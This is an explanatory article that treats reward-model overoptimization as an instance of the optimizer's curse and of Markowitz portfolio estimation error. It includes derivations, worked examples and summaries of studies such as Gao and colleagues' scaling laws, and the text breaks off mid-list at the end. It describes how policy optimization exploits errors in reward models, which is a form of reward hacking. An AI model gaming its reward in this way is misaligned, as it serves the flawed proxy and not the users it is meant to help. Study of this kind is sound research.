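# Do optimizers exploit the errors of imperfect reward models, and do the remedies of portfolio theory help?

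## What happens when an optimizer is given estimates instead of true values?

Portfolio optimization uses mathematics to decide how to divide money among assets. Reward-based training adjusts a language model (an AI system that generates text) to produce responses people prefer. In both, a program searches a large set of options for the one with the highest value, but it has to rely on estimates because nobody can observe the true values. An investor has forecasts of what each asset will earn, and a developer of language models has scores from a second model trained to imitate human judgments. Some of these estimates are too high and some too low, and a search for the highest estimate tends to select one that is too high.

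### Training a language model against a reward model

As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and then to imitate good responses written by people. Imitation works less well when the goal is politeness or a certain tone, because there is no single correct response to copy. People can still say which of two responses they prefer, so developers collect these comparisons and fit a reward model to them.

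A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number, with higher numbers for better responses. The usual link between these numbers and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A gap of zero between two scores gives a probability of 50%, a gap of one about 73%, and a gap of three about 95%. Adding the same amount to every score changes none of these probabilities, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Fitting the reward model means finding the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice the reward model is usually a language model too, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

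Let r be the true reward, the quality the reward model is meant to capture, and r̂ the reward model's estimate of it. The estimation error is e, so r̂ = r + e. The error arises because annotators disagree and make mistakes, the comparisons are limited in number, and people's choices in a labelling task are not quite what users want later. Lambert concludes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which has the same title as the survey, that even a nearly perfectly trained reward model is at best correlated with how well the language model serves its users.

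Developers use r̂ in two main ways. The simpler is best-of-n selection. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) gives the standard definition, in which the developer draws n responses from the language model, scores each with r̂, and returns the highest-scoring one. This needs no further training, and each additional draw raises the highest score by less, on average, than the one before.

The other way is to train the language model itself. Seen as a probability distribution over responses, the model is a policy, π. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

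E[r̂(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average estimated reward. In the second, π_ref is the reference policy, the model as it was before reward training, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new distribution has moved from it. The KL coefficient β sets the price of moving. Without the penalty, Liu and colleagues warn, the policy may drift far from the reference policy and exploit weaknesses of the reward model. This objective has an exact solution:

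π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Actual training only approximates it, but the formula makes the role of β easy to see. Take two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, one of which scores one point higher. With β = 0.5, the solution makes the higher-scoring response e², or about seven, times as likely as the other. With β = 0.1 the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000. It makes no difference to either figure whether the extra point comes from r or from e.

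One score is often not enough, so training now commonly draws on several sources of reward. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists verifiable rules, task-specific evaluators and learned reward models. Because the optimizer needs a single number, developers combine the scores into a composite reward, typically a weighted sum w₁r̂₁ + … + w_J r̂_J over J reward models. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains research agents, the largest weight goes to the verdicts of a judge (a language model prompted to score) on a list of criteria, and smaller terms reward correct format, good citations and enough use of search tools. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that such sums are simple but sensitive to scale, since a reward that runs from 0 to 100 will dominate one that runs from 0 to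 1 unless the weights compensate. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes the combining step as an engineering choice that teams tune for each project, assuming that some setting will work.

### Choosing a portfolio

Harry Markowitz gave portfolio choice its standard mathematical form in 1952. In the account of Boyd, Johansson and colleagues (2024), in *Markowitz Portfolio Construction at Seventy*, the investor first forms beliefs about N assets: a list μ of their expected returns, and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each return varies and how far the returns move together. A mean-variance optimizer then chooses the weights w, the fraction of the money in each asset, to maximize

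μᵀw − γ wᵀΣw, with the weights summing to one.

The first term is the portfolio's expected return. If half the money is in an asset with an expected return of 8% and half in one with 5%, this is 6.5%. The second term is the variance of the portfolio's return, a measure of risk, multiplied by the investor's risk aversion γ. If two assets are equally risky and their returns are unrelated, an even split has half the variance of either one alone, which is the mathematical case for diversification. *Simple Portfolios that Deliver Consistent Decent Returns* (2026) explains that an investor with γ near zero puts everything into the asset with the highest expected return, while one with a very large γ holds only cash, if cash is an option.

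Like the objective for language models, this one is an estimated gain minus a penalty, but it penalizes variance rather than distance from the reference policy. A portfolio optimizer also chooses the weights w, whereas in reward training people normally fix the weights of the composite reward and the optimizer adjusts the policy.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that a decision maker who always takes the option with the highest estimate will, on average, get less than the estimate. This happens even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions.

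*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof that compares the chosen option, k, with the truly best option, m. The estimate for k is at least as high as the estimate for m, because k was chosen, and the true value of k is at most the true value of m. The overstatement of k is therefore at least as large as the error in the estimate of m. That error averages zero, because the true values alone determine which option is m, before any estimate exists. So the overstatement of k averages at least zero, and its average is strictly positive whenever there is some chance of choosing wrongly.

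Smith and Winkler's simplest example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, has three options whose true values are all zero. The estimates of those values have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, and all of it is error. This average rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

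The expected overstatement is largest when the options have equal true values. If the true values are −1, 0 and 1, the option with the highest estimate is the best one 73% of the time, and the expected overstatement falls to 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after finding a mistake in their simulation, so the curse fades more slowly than they first reported. The curse is also weaker when errors are positively correlated across options. An error that shifts every estimate by the same amount doesn't change which option is chosen, and it averages out to zero.

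### The best of sixteen responses

Best-of-n selection fits this setting because it chooses among n responses using one estimated reward for each. The figures below are calculated from assumptions, not measured. Suppose the true rewards r of the candidate responses to a prompt are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance V_r = 1. Suppose the errors e are also independent normal draws, with mean zero and variance V_e = 1, and are independent of the true rewards. The scores r̂ = r + e then have variance V_r + V_e = 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41.

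When n = 16, the highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77, a constant that Hu and Tang (2026) also use in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. The winner's expected score is therefore 1.41 × 1.77, or about 2.50. True reward and error have the same distribution here and contribute to the score in the same way, so each accounts for half of it. On average, the winner's true reward is about 1.25, and its score overstates that by about 1.25.

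| Candidates n | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true reward | Expected true reward of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |

Selection still raised the expected true reward, from zero for a response drawn at random to 1.25 for the selected response. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the same point in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), when he writes that the curse makes us too optimistic about a decision's outcome but doesn't necessarily make the decision bad.

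The last column shows a second loss. Someone who could see the true rewards would pick a response worth 1.77 on average, about 0.52 more than choosing by score achieves. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, call this loss regret and keep it separate from overstatement, because a method can do well on one and badly on the other. In their simulations of online experiments, deploying the treatment with the highest average was the best way to keep regret low, even when that treatment's estimate needed correcting.

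### Correcting the winner's score

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The decision maker states in advance how the true values are likely to spread (the prior), and then replaces each estimate with the average true value to expect given that estimate (the posterior mean). Under the normal assumptions above this is one multiplication:

E[r | r̂] = V_r/(V_r + V_e) · r̂.

The ratio is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of r from r̂, which equals the covariance of r and r̂ divided by the variance of r̂. Since e is independent of r, the covariance is V_r and the variance is V_r + V_e. If the true rewards have a nonzero mean m, the prediction is m plus the ratio times (r̂ − m).

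When V_r = V_e = 1, the ratio is one half, so multiplying the winner's score of 2.50 by it gives 1.25, the correct expected true reward. The formula doesn't need to account for n or for which candidate won, because selection depends only on the scores. Candidates with a score of 2.5 have an average true reward of 1.25 whether they win or lose.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive the same ratio for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They call the effect "regressional Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They note that if nothing else went wrong, the true reward would always rise with the score, as it does down the columns of the table. The curse in this form therefore produces overstatement but cannot by itself cause overoptimization, in which further optimization stops raising the true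 reward. Gao and colleagues did observe overoptimization in their experiments.

Halving all sixteen scores improves the forecast but keeps them in the same order, so the same response wins. The correction can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives an example with ten boxes of coins. One box has an exact label of 50 coins. The labels on the other nine may be off by about twenty either way, and the highest of them is 60. All nine actually hold 45 coins, so the box marked 60 is a worse pick than the box marked 50. A posterior mean that accounted for the size of the errors would favour the box with the exact label.

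The guarantee also depends on knowing the variances. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that it fails if the assumed prior differs from the real spread of values, and it also fails if the assumed error variance is wrong. In the example above, someone who assumed V_e was 0.25 when it was really 1 would multiply the estimate by 0.8 and expect 2.00 from a response worth 1.25.

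Hu and Tang tested a formula of this family with inputs taken from data. Language models rewrote their own instructions, four versions at a time, and a program kept the best-scoring version if it beat the current one. In the first round, when versions were scored on 16 test questions, the scores of accepted versions overstated their improvement by an average of 9.1 percentage points, and the formula predicted 9.0. With 64 questions, the overstatement was 3.2 points and the prediction was 3.8. Predictions for individual tasks and models missed by several points, so the agreement holds only on average. The test also favoured the formula, because the noise came from the small number of questions and Hu and Tang could compute its variance. A reward model's errors don't have such a simple source, and V_e is hard to estimate without observations of the true reward.

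### Balancing several estimates

A mean-variance optimizer has finer control than best-of-sixteen selection, which takes one candidate and leaves the rest. It can raise the weight of any asset with an overestimated return or underestimated risk by whatever amount the estimates favour and, where the rules allow, bet against assets with underestimated returns. Training against a composite reward covers an enormous range of possible responses, and can give up a little on one reward model's score for a larger gain on another's, whether or not the gain is real. Even when a model is highly accurate, optimization "can systematically exploit its prediction errors", according to *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025).

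Researchers in finance have argued for decades about optimizing with estimates. Some call mean-variance optimization a method for maximizing estimation error. Boyd and colleagues grant that a naive version can perform poorly, but hold that standard techniques for handling uncertain inputs easily control the problem. For language models, we can likewise ask whether optimizers that balance several estimates systematically select for error and, if they do, how far remedies like those investors use can reduce it.

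## Why are mean-variance optimizers called error maximizers?

The name comes from Richard Michaud, an investment researcher who wanted to explain why so many professional investors ignored Markowitz's method. In *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, Michaud (1989) found their indifference understandable. Michaud thought the method's main problem was its tendency "to maximize the effects of errors in the input assumptions". Without constraints, it can do worse than equal weighting, which gives every asset the same share and requires no estimates. Michaud still rated it above many ad hoc techniques because it combines an investor's objectives and constraints in one calculation, and thought that careful adjustment of the inputs could make it more useful.

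### From estimates to positions

Kan and Zhou (2005), in *Optimal Portfolio Choice with Parameter Uncertainty*, work with a convenient variant of the mean-variance objective. The investor can hold or borrow cash, so the weights on the risky assets need not sum to one, and μ stands for expected returns in excess of the return on cash. The variance carries a factor of γ/2 instead of γ:

μᵀw − (γ/2) wᵀΣw.

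At the best weights the derivative, μ − γΣw, equals zero, which gives

w* = Σ⁻¹μ/γ.

Nobody knows μ and Σ, so the standard "plug-in" approach replaces them with estimates: ŵ = Σ̂⁻¹μ̂/γ. Errors in both estimates pass into the weights, and the formula amplifies these errors in two ways.

If the assets are uncorrelated, the weight on each one is its estimated return divided by γ times its variance, so an estimate that is twice the true return doubles the position.

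Inverting Σ also magnifies errors. We can regroup N correlated assets into N portfolios whose returns are uncorrelated (the eigenvectors of Σ). The optimizer's position in each portfolio is the portfolio's estimated return divided by γ times its estimated variance, so halving the estimated variance doubles the position. For a given estimated return, the optimizer therefore bets most on the portfolios with the lowest estimated variance, and these are the ones whose variance a sample tends to understate. *High-Dimensionality Effects in the Markowitz Problem and Other Quadratic Programs* (El Karoui, 2010) considers 100 assets and a year of daily returns, about 250 observations. If the assets were uncorrelated and each had a variance of one, every such portfolio would also have a variance of one. But the smallest variance estimated from the sample would be about (1 − √(100/250))², or 0.14, so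 the optimizer's position in that portfolio would be about seven times too large.

El Karoui shows that when returns are normally distributed, the estimated variance of the optimized portfolio is roughly 1 − N/T times the lowest variance actually attainable, or 60% of it in this example. According to Kan and Zhou, the average effect on positions is to multiply them by T/(T − N − 2), which is 1.8 for 25 assets and 60 months of data.

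### Two nearly identical assets

Take two assets that both have a true expected return of 8% above cash and a volatility (the standard deviation of the return) of 20%. Their correlation is 0.9. Since they are interchangeable, the best split is 50/50. Now let the estimate for the first asset be 9% and every other input be correct. The rows of Σ⁻¹ are proportional to (1, −0.9) and (−0.9, 1), so the weights are proportional to

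9 − 0.9 × 8 = 1.8 and 8 − 0.9 × 9 = −0.1.

Scaling these to sum to one gives the tangency portfolio, the fully invested mix with the highest estimated return per unit of volatility. It has 106% in the first asset and −6% in the second. The negative weight is a short position, in which the investor borrows an asset, sells it, and gains if its price falls.

A one-point error has this much effect because the assets move so closely together. Buying both has a variance proportional to 1 + 0.9, while buying one and shorting the other has a variance proportional to 1 − 0.9. The optimizer divides expected returns by these variances, so a point of return on the difference between the assets counts 19 times as much as a point on their sum. *1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006) uses the same example with a correlation of 0.99 and gets weights of 635% and −535%. The table shows the results for other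 correlations.

| Correlation | Weights when the estimates are 9% and 8% | Volatility of that portfolio | Volatility of the 50/50 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% / 47% | 14.2% | 14.1% |
| 0.5 | 59% / 41% | 17.4% | 17.3% |
| 0.9 | 106% / −6% | 20.1% | 19.5% |
| 0.99 | 635% / −535% | 25.9% | 19.9% |

Every portfolio in the table has a true expected return of 8%, so the mistake harms the investor only by adding risk. It adds very little risk up to a correlation of 0.9, even though the weights are badly wrong.

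An error of one percentage point is small for real data, though. If an asset has 20% volatility, its average return over five years has a standard error of about nine percentage points a year. If two such assets have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between their average returns has a standard error of four points.

### What estimated returns cost

Kan and Zhou calculated the exact average loss from estimation error. They assume that monthly returns are independent and normally distributed, and that the investor estimates μ by averaging T months of data. The errors e = μ̂ − μ therefore have mean zero and covariance Σ/T. For now, we also assume that the investor knows Σ.

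An investor who knew μ could achieve a utility (the value of the objective) of at most θ²/2γ, where θ² = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ. Here θ is the Sharpe ratio of the true tangency portfolio, which is its expected return above cash divided by its volatility.

The plug-in investor holds ŵ = Σ⁻¹μ̂/γ, and evaluates it with the same estimates that produced it. That gives μ̂ᵀΣ⁻¹μ̂/2γ, and writing μ̂ as μ + e turns the numerator into

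θ² + 2eᵀΣ⁻¹μ + eᵀΣ⁻¹e.

The middle term averages zero. The last one averages N/T, because the error covariance Σ/T cancels Σ⁻¹ and leaves 1/T for each of the N assets. So the expected estimated utility is

(θ² + N/T)/2γ.

Evaluating the same weights with the true μ gives (θ² − eᵀΣ⁻¹e)/2γ, so the expected true utility is

(θ² − N/T)/2γ.

The second formula is Kan and Zhou's, and the first follows from their assumptions. On average, the investor loses N/(2γT) compared with perfect knowledge. The estimate overstates the portfolio's actual performance by exactly twice that, because the estimate is above what perfect knowledge would achieve by the same amount that the actual performance is below it.

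Let θ² = 0.04 a month (a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.2), N = 25, T = 60 and γ = 3, so that N/T is 0.417, about ten times θ². Each utility can be read as a certainty equivalent, the riskless monthly return above cash that the investor would accept in exchange for the portfolio. With perfect knowledge, the investor would have a utility of 0.67% a month. The portfolio chosen from estimates has an average estimated utility of 7.6% and an average true utility of −6.3%. Kan and Zhou point out that when θ² is below N/T, the investor would do better to hold only cash, which has a utility of zero. In this example, θ² is below N/T until the investor has 625 months of data, or 52 years.

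These formulas also show that the name "error maximizer" is more accurate when data are scarce. The optimizer maximizes the sum of real value and error. In this example, error accounts for 91% of the estimated utility, but with a hundred times as much data it would account for 9%.

Investors also have to estimate the covariance matrix, Σ. *The Decision Geometry of Covariance Estimation for the Global Minimum-Variance Portfolio* (2026) reports the usual view in the literature that errors in expected returns do far more damage than errors in covariances. Kan and Zhou agree when the ratio of assets to months of data, N/T, is small, but find that the two kinds of error magnify each other when it is large. For ten assets, 60 months and a Sharpe ratio of 0.2, by their formulas, estimating only the expected returns loses 417% of the utility available with perfect knowledge, estimating only the covariances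 loses 43%, and estimating both loses 847%. With the same assets and Sharpe ratio, the plug-in portfolio needs at least 296 months of data to beat cash.

In the 25-asset example, estimating Σ from the same 60 months lowers the expected true utility from −6.3% to about −43% a month. Most of the −43% is a penalty for variance rather than an expected loss of money. The variance comes from enormous positions, which few real investors would be allowed to take.

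### Optimized portfolios against equal weighting

Jobson and Korkie tested mean-variance optimization by simulation in 1981. They drew artificial return histories from known true values, optimized a portfolio on each history, and scored the portfolios with the true values. *Estimation Error and Portfolio Optimization* (Michaud and Michaud, 2007) reports that equal weighting beat the unconstrained optimized portfolios.

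The best-known test on market data is *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009), which compares equal weighting with 14 models on seven sets of monthly returns. Many of the models were designed to cope with estimation error. Each month, the researchers estimated the inputs from the previous 120 months, formed the portfolios and recorded the next month's return. None of the 14 models was consistently better than equal weighting on Sharpe ratio, certainty equivalent or turnover (the amount of trading required).

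DeMiguel and colleagues report in the 2006 draft how the plain plug-in optimizer did. These are monthly Sharpe ratios on three of the datasets:

| Dataset | Optimized and evaluated on the same data | Optimized, evaluated on later months | Equal weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stock sectors | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| International stock indexes | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| US portfolios sorted by size and value, plus four factors | 0.54 | −0.00 | 0.18 |

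The first column shows what an investor would see when checking the optimizer on the data used to fit it. In later months, the optimizer's advantage over equal weighting disappeared in all three datasets.

The weights were extreme, with the position in the world index ranging from about −80,000% to +256,000% in the international dataset. This is partly because the researchers divided the weights by their sum, which can be close to zero. A portfolio chosen only to minimize variance, without using expected returns, kept the same position between −140% and +124%. *Extreme mean-variance solutions* (2009) argues that such weights are due less to estimation error than to the lack of realistic constraints. The 2006 draft partly supports this, since models that banned short positions did much better than unconstrained models designed to correct for estimation error, though they still didn't consistently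 beat equal weighting.

DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how much data the plug-in optimizer would need. If the investor knows Σ, equal weighting has the higher expected utility whenever

θ² − S² < N/T,

where S is the Sharpe ratio of the equally weighted portfolio. For the US stock market they set θ = 0.15 and S = 0.12 a month. With 25 assets the optimizer then needs 25/(0.0225 − 0.0144), or about 3,090 months, which is 257 years. Their full calculation, with Σ estimated too, also gives a little over 3,000 months, and about 6,000 for 50 assets.

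This widely quoted figure depends heavily on the two Sharpe ratios, which are close together here. If equal weighting is nearly as good as the best portfolio, even a small estimation error wipes out the possible gain from optimizing. With θ = 0.40 and S = 0.20, which the researchers also consider, the formula gives 208 months. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) adds that equal weighting can beat the estimated tangency portfolio while remaining far from the true one. The good record of equal weighting is therefore evidence of bad estimates and doesn't show that equal weights are close to ideal.

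### Replications and objections

*The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the study with data up to 2023. Again, no strategy won on every dataset and measure. But equal weighting lost more often, with rivals achieving a significantly higher Sharpe ratio in 19 of 72 comparisons, up from 5. Gelmini and Uberti think the probable reason is that recent markets have been more volatile. The plain optimizer's results varied widely. Its monthly Sharpe ratio was 0.42 against 0.19 for equal weighting on one dataset, but 0.06 against 0.22 on a dataset of US industries. On the industry dataset, its ratio rose to 0.39 when the researchers used all past data instead of only the latest 120 months.

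The choice of datasets may also matter. In *Sample Selection Bias and 1/N*, Li suspects that reported wins over equal weighting arise because researchers usually test on only a few preselected stock portfolios, and proposes a test that uses many more.

Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, blame the disappointing results of these tests on estimating expected returns from short rolling samples, which often produce implausible forecasts. When they used longer histories, or even simple but plausible assumptions, optimized portfolios usually beat equal weighting on later data. This fits the N/T formula, in which more data or a better source of forecasts reduces the damage. The disappointing results therefore depend on how the inputs were estimated as well as on the optimizer.

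Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019), in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimisation*, add forecasting skill to the calculation. They measure it by the information coefficient (IC), the correlation between forecast and realized returns, which earlier studies put between zero and 0.1. In their model, skill and estimation error enter expected utility through the term (N − 1)(IC² − 1/T), where N is the number of assets and T the number of months of data. Other things equal, adding assets therefore raises expected utility if the IC exceeds 1/√T and reduces it if the IC is lower. That threshold is 0.13 for 60 months of data and 0.09 for 120, so an investor with an IC of 0.1 falls short with 60 months and only narrowly exceeds it with 120. A rejoinder from Michaud's firm, *Comment on Allen, Lizieri and Satchell*, cites simulations in which an optimizer needed an IC of 0.3 or more to outperform equal weighting.

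Allen and colleagues also criticize the 3,000-month calculation for holding the Sharpe ratios fixed as the number of assets grows. In US data from 1926 to 2013, dividing the market into 48 industries instead of five raised the Sharpe ratio of the mean-variance portfolio from 0.16 to 0.37. If these ratios come from the same data as the weights, they are inflated too, because the squared Sharpe ratio estimated from T months of data on N assets exceeds the true one by about N/T. But with more than a thousand months of data, correcting for this lowers the 0.37 only to about 0.30. The objection therefore holds, and the number of months needed should grow more slowly with the number of assets than DeMiguel and colleagues calculated.

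### Do errors among similar assets matter?

Mark Kritzman, an author of the 2010 defence, had already attacked the name in a 2006 article, *Are Optimizers Error Maximizers?* The chapter *Error Maximization*, in a later book he co-wrote, accepts the mechanism and grants that adding more assets usually makes the effect of errors worse. It disputes how much harm the errors do, because the weights are most sensitive to errors when assets are similar, and holding the wrong one then makes little difference to the return.

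The two-asset example supports this at a correlation of 0.9, where the wrong weights raised volatility only from 19.5% to 20.1%. At 0.99 the assets are even more alike, but the same error raised volatility from 19.9% to 25.9%. The larger increase comes from short positions. Without them, the highest possible volatility is 20%, from putting everything into one of the two assets. An investor who can go short may bet several times the value of the portfolio on a difference between the assets that doesn't exist. Kritzman's argument is therefore much stronger for portfolios with limits on their positions.

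Michaud (2019), in a *Comment on* Kritzman's article, reran its two examples as simulations. Michaud treated the article's inputs as the truth, generated 60-month histories from them, optimized on each history and scored the results with the true inputs. In the first example, eight country stock indexes had nearly identical expected returns. The annual utilities were:

| Risk aversion | Optimized with the true inputs | Equal weighting | Optimized with estimates, average |
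|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −2.0 |

The corresponding Sharpe ratios were 37% with the true inputs, 35% for equal weighting and 30% on average with estimates.

Michaud has a commercial interest in the answer. The note recommends a patented resampling method that he co-invented, and he is chief executive of New Frontier Advisors, which holds an exclusive licence to it. The figures come from a simple calculation on Kritzman's inputs, though. At the lowest risk aversion, equal weighting lost only 0.1 compared with perfect knowledge, so the exact allocation mattered as little as Kritzman said. But optimizing with estimates lost 1.2, and the loss grew to 2.9 at the highest risk aversion. One likely reason is that countries with similar expected returns can still differ in volatility, so a wrong estimate can move money into riskier markets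 without raising the expected return.

Kritzman's second example used four indexes with very different inputs, so optimization could help more. Estimation error still reduced the optimized portfolio's utility substantially, to about that of an equally weighted portfolio.

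## Is training against a reward model the same problem?

When training changes a language model only slightly, the problem has the same mathematical form as mean-variance optimization, and the same formula gives the amount by which estimation errors reduce the result. The match gets worse with larger changes. In many experiments the true reward rises and then falls as training continues, and the portfolio formulas do not produce that fall.

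### The reference policy as a benchmark portfolio

Many professional investors start from a benchmark, such as a stock index, and decide how far to depart from it. They hold more of some companies and less of others, and the departures sum to zero because money for one asset has to come from the others. Training against a reward model has the same form, since it starts from a reference policy that gives every response a probability and moves probability from some responses to others.

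| Portfolio choice | Reward training |
|---|---|
| Assets | Possible responses to a prompt |
| Estimated expected return | Estimated reward r̂ |
| Benchmark portfolio | Reference policy π_ref |
| Departures from the benchmark weights | Changes in the responses' probabilities |
| Variance of the departures | Twice the KL divergence, for small changes |
| Risk aversion γ | KL coefficient β |

Few researchers have compared training against a reward model to choosing a portfolio. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) come close in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*. Their training method favours responses with a high estimated reward relative to its variance, and they liken this to the Sharpe ratio.

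### Small departures from the reference policy

Take one prompt, and let δ(y) be the fraction by which training changes the probability of response y:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · (1 + δ(y)).

A δ of 0.1 means a response is 10% more likely than under the reference policy. Probabilities sum to one, so δ averages zero over responses drawn from the reference policy. All the averages, variances and covariances that follow are over such responses.

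The KL divergence is the average of (1 + δ) log(1 + δ). For small δ this is about δ + δ²/2, and the first term averages zero, so

KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≈ ½ Var(δ).

Training raises the average estimated reward by the average of δ · r̂, which equals Cov(δ, r̂). Apart from a constant, the objective is therefore

Cov(δ, r̂) − (β/2) Var(δ),

and it is highest when

δ(y) = (r̂(y) − mean r̂)/β.

With β = 2, a response that scores one point above average becomes 50% more likely. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) take both steps in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, approximating the KL divergence by a weighted squared distance and getting an update proportional to the centred reward. The gain formulas below, and their match with the portfolio result, are derived from these steps and are not published findings.

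The solution has the same form as the investor's w* = Σ⁻¹μ/γ, but a diagonal matrix with entries 1/π_ref(y) replaces Σ. Reward training is easier in this respect, because developers know π_ref, whereas investors have to estimate Σ. Because the matrix is diagonal, the penalty also treats responses like uncorrelated assets, so it gives no reason to make the kind of huge opposite bets on two nearly identical responses that the optimizer made on two nearly identical stocks.

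Now assume that the errors e are uncorrelated with the true rewards r across responses. Putting the solution for δ into the covariances gives

- an estimated gain of Var(r̂)/β = (V_r + V_e)/β,
- a true gain of Cov(r̂, r)/β = V_r/β,
- a KL divergence of (V_r + V_e)/2β²,
- and a true gain, net of the KL penalty, of (V_r − V_e)/2β.

An investor who knows Σ but estimates expected returns has an expected true utility of (θ² − N/T)/2γ. The formula for training against a reward model has the same form, with V_r in place of θ² and V_e in place of N/T. In both cases, the true differences between options determine the possible gain, and the errors are subtracted from it. When V_e exceeds V_r, the developer's own objective would be higher without any training, just as an investor with θ² below N/T does better in cash.

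N/T is an average over the return histories an investor might have seen, while V_e describes one reward model's errors over many responses. Sampling errors in returns are also assumed to be unrelated to the true returns, but a reward model's errors may well be related to the true reward.

### A worked example

Let V_r = 1 and β = 2.

| | No error | V_e = 0.5 | V_e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated gain | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
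| True gain | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| KL divergence | 0.125 | 0.188 | 0.375 |
| KL penalty | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| True gain net of the penalty | 0.25 | 0.125 | −0.25 |

The true gain is the same in every column. Error inflates the estimate and moves the policy further from the reference policy, but the extra movement brings no true reward.

Whether that movement is a real loss depends on what the penalty stands for. Banerjee and colleagues argue for staying close to the reference policy partly because it has abilities, acquired at great expense, that the reward doesn't measure. If β weights the loss of those abilities correctly, training with V_e = 2 does net harm. If moving away from the reference policy does no harm, the only damage in this example is the overstatement.

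If developers limit the KL divergence directly, training against an imperfect reward model achieves a fraction √(V_r/(V_r + V_e)) of the true gain that a perfect one would achieve at the same KL divergence. With V_r = 1, that fraction is 82% for V_e = 0.5 and 58% for V_e = 2.

### When does the approximation hold?

The formula for δ requires scores to differ from their average by much less than β. The example meets this condition poorly, since β is 2 and the scores have a standard deviation of 1.22 when V_e = 0.5 and 1.73 when V_e = 2. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula gives a negative probability to every response that scores more than two points below average, which is 5% of responses in the first case and 12% in the second.

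The gain formulas are more reliable. If r and e are independent and normally distributed, the exact solution, which multiplies each probability by exp(r̂/β), shifts the average score by (V_r + V_e)/β and leaves the spread unchanged. All four formulas are then exact for any β. With other distributions, they are reliable only for large β. For example, a score that runs from 0 to 1 cannot gain more than 1, however small β is.

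Simulations by Banerjee and colleagues also suggest that their small-departure theory tolerates some violation of its assumptions. The theory strictly requires that no probability reaches zero, which limits how far the policy can move from the reference policy. Under the theory, the chance that optimizing on noisy rewards leaves the policy no better than the reference policy is 3.5%. The simulated chance was 3.3% at 25 times the largest permitted squared distance, but 9.9% at 200 times. Real training of language models always exceeds the limit, because some whole responses are so improbable that the permitted distance is vanishingly small.

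The variance of δ equals the chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance. If half of this divergence were the penalty, the formula for δ would be exact until some probability reached zero. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes a training method based on this divergence, on the grounds that overoptimization provably makes standard KL-regularized methods need more data than necessary.

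### What the derivation predicts

Experimenters usually plot reward against the square root of the KL divergence. Eliminating β from the formulas gives

true gain = √2 · V_r/√(V_r + V_e) · √KL,

estimated gain = √2 · √(V_r + V_e) · √KL.

The estimated and true gains both follow straight lines, and the true gain equals the estimated gain times V_r/(V_r + V_e), the same ratio that corrects a winner's score. Best-of-n selection follows nearly the same lines when scores are normal. Its KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.84 for n = 16. With this value and V_r = V_e = 1, the formula gives a true gain of 1.35, close to the 1.25 calculated earlier for the best of sixteen responses.

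Training against a perfect reward model would raise the true reward by √(2V_r · KL). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that no policy can do better than this when true rewards are normally distributed.

### The first measured curves

Measuring overoptimization with people is expensive, because they would have to judge new responses at every stage of training. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimized a language model from the GPT-3 series against each one.

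With d = √KL and fitted constants a and b, the gold reward followed

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-n selection,
- d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

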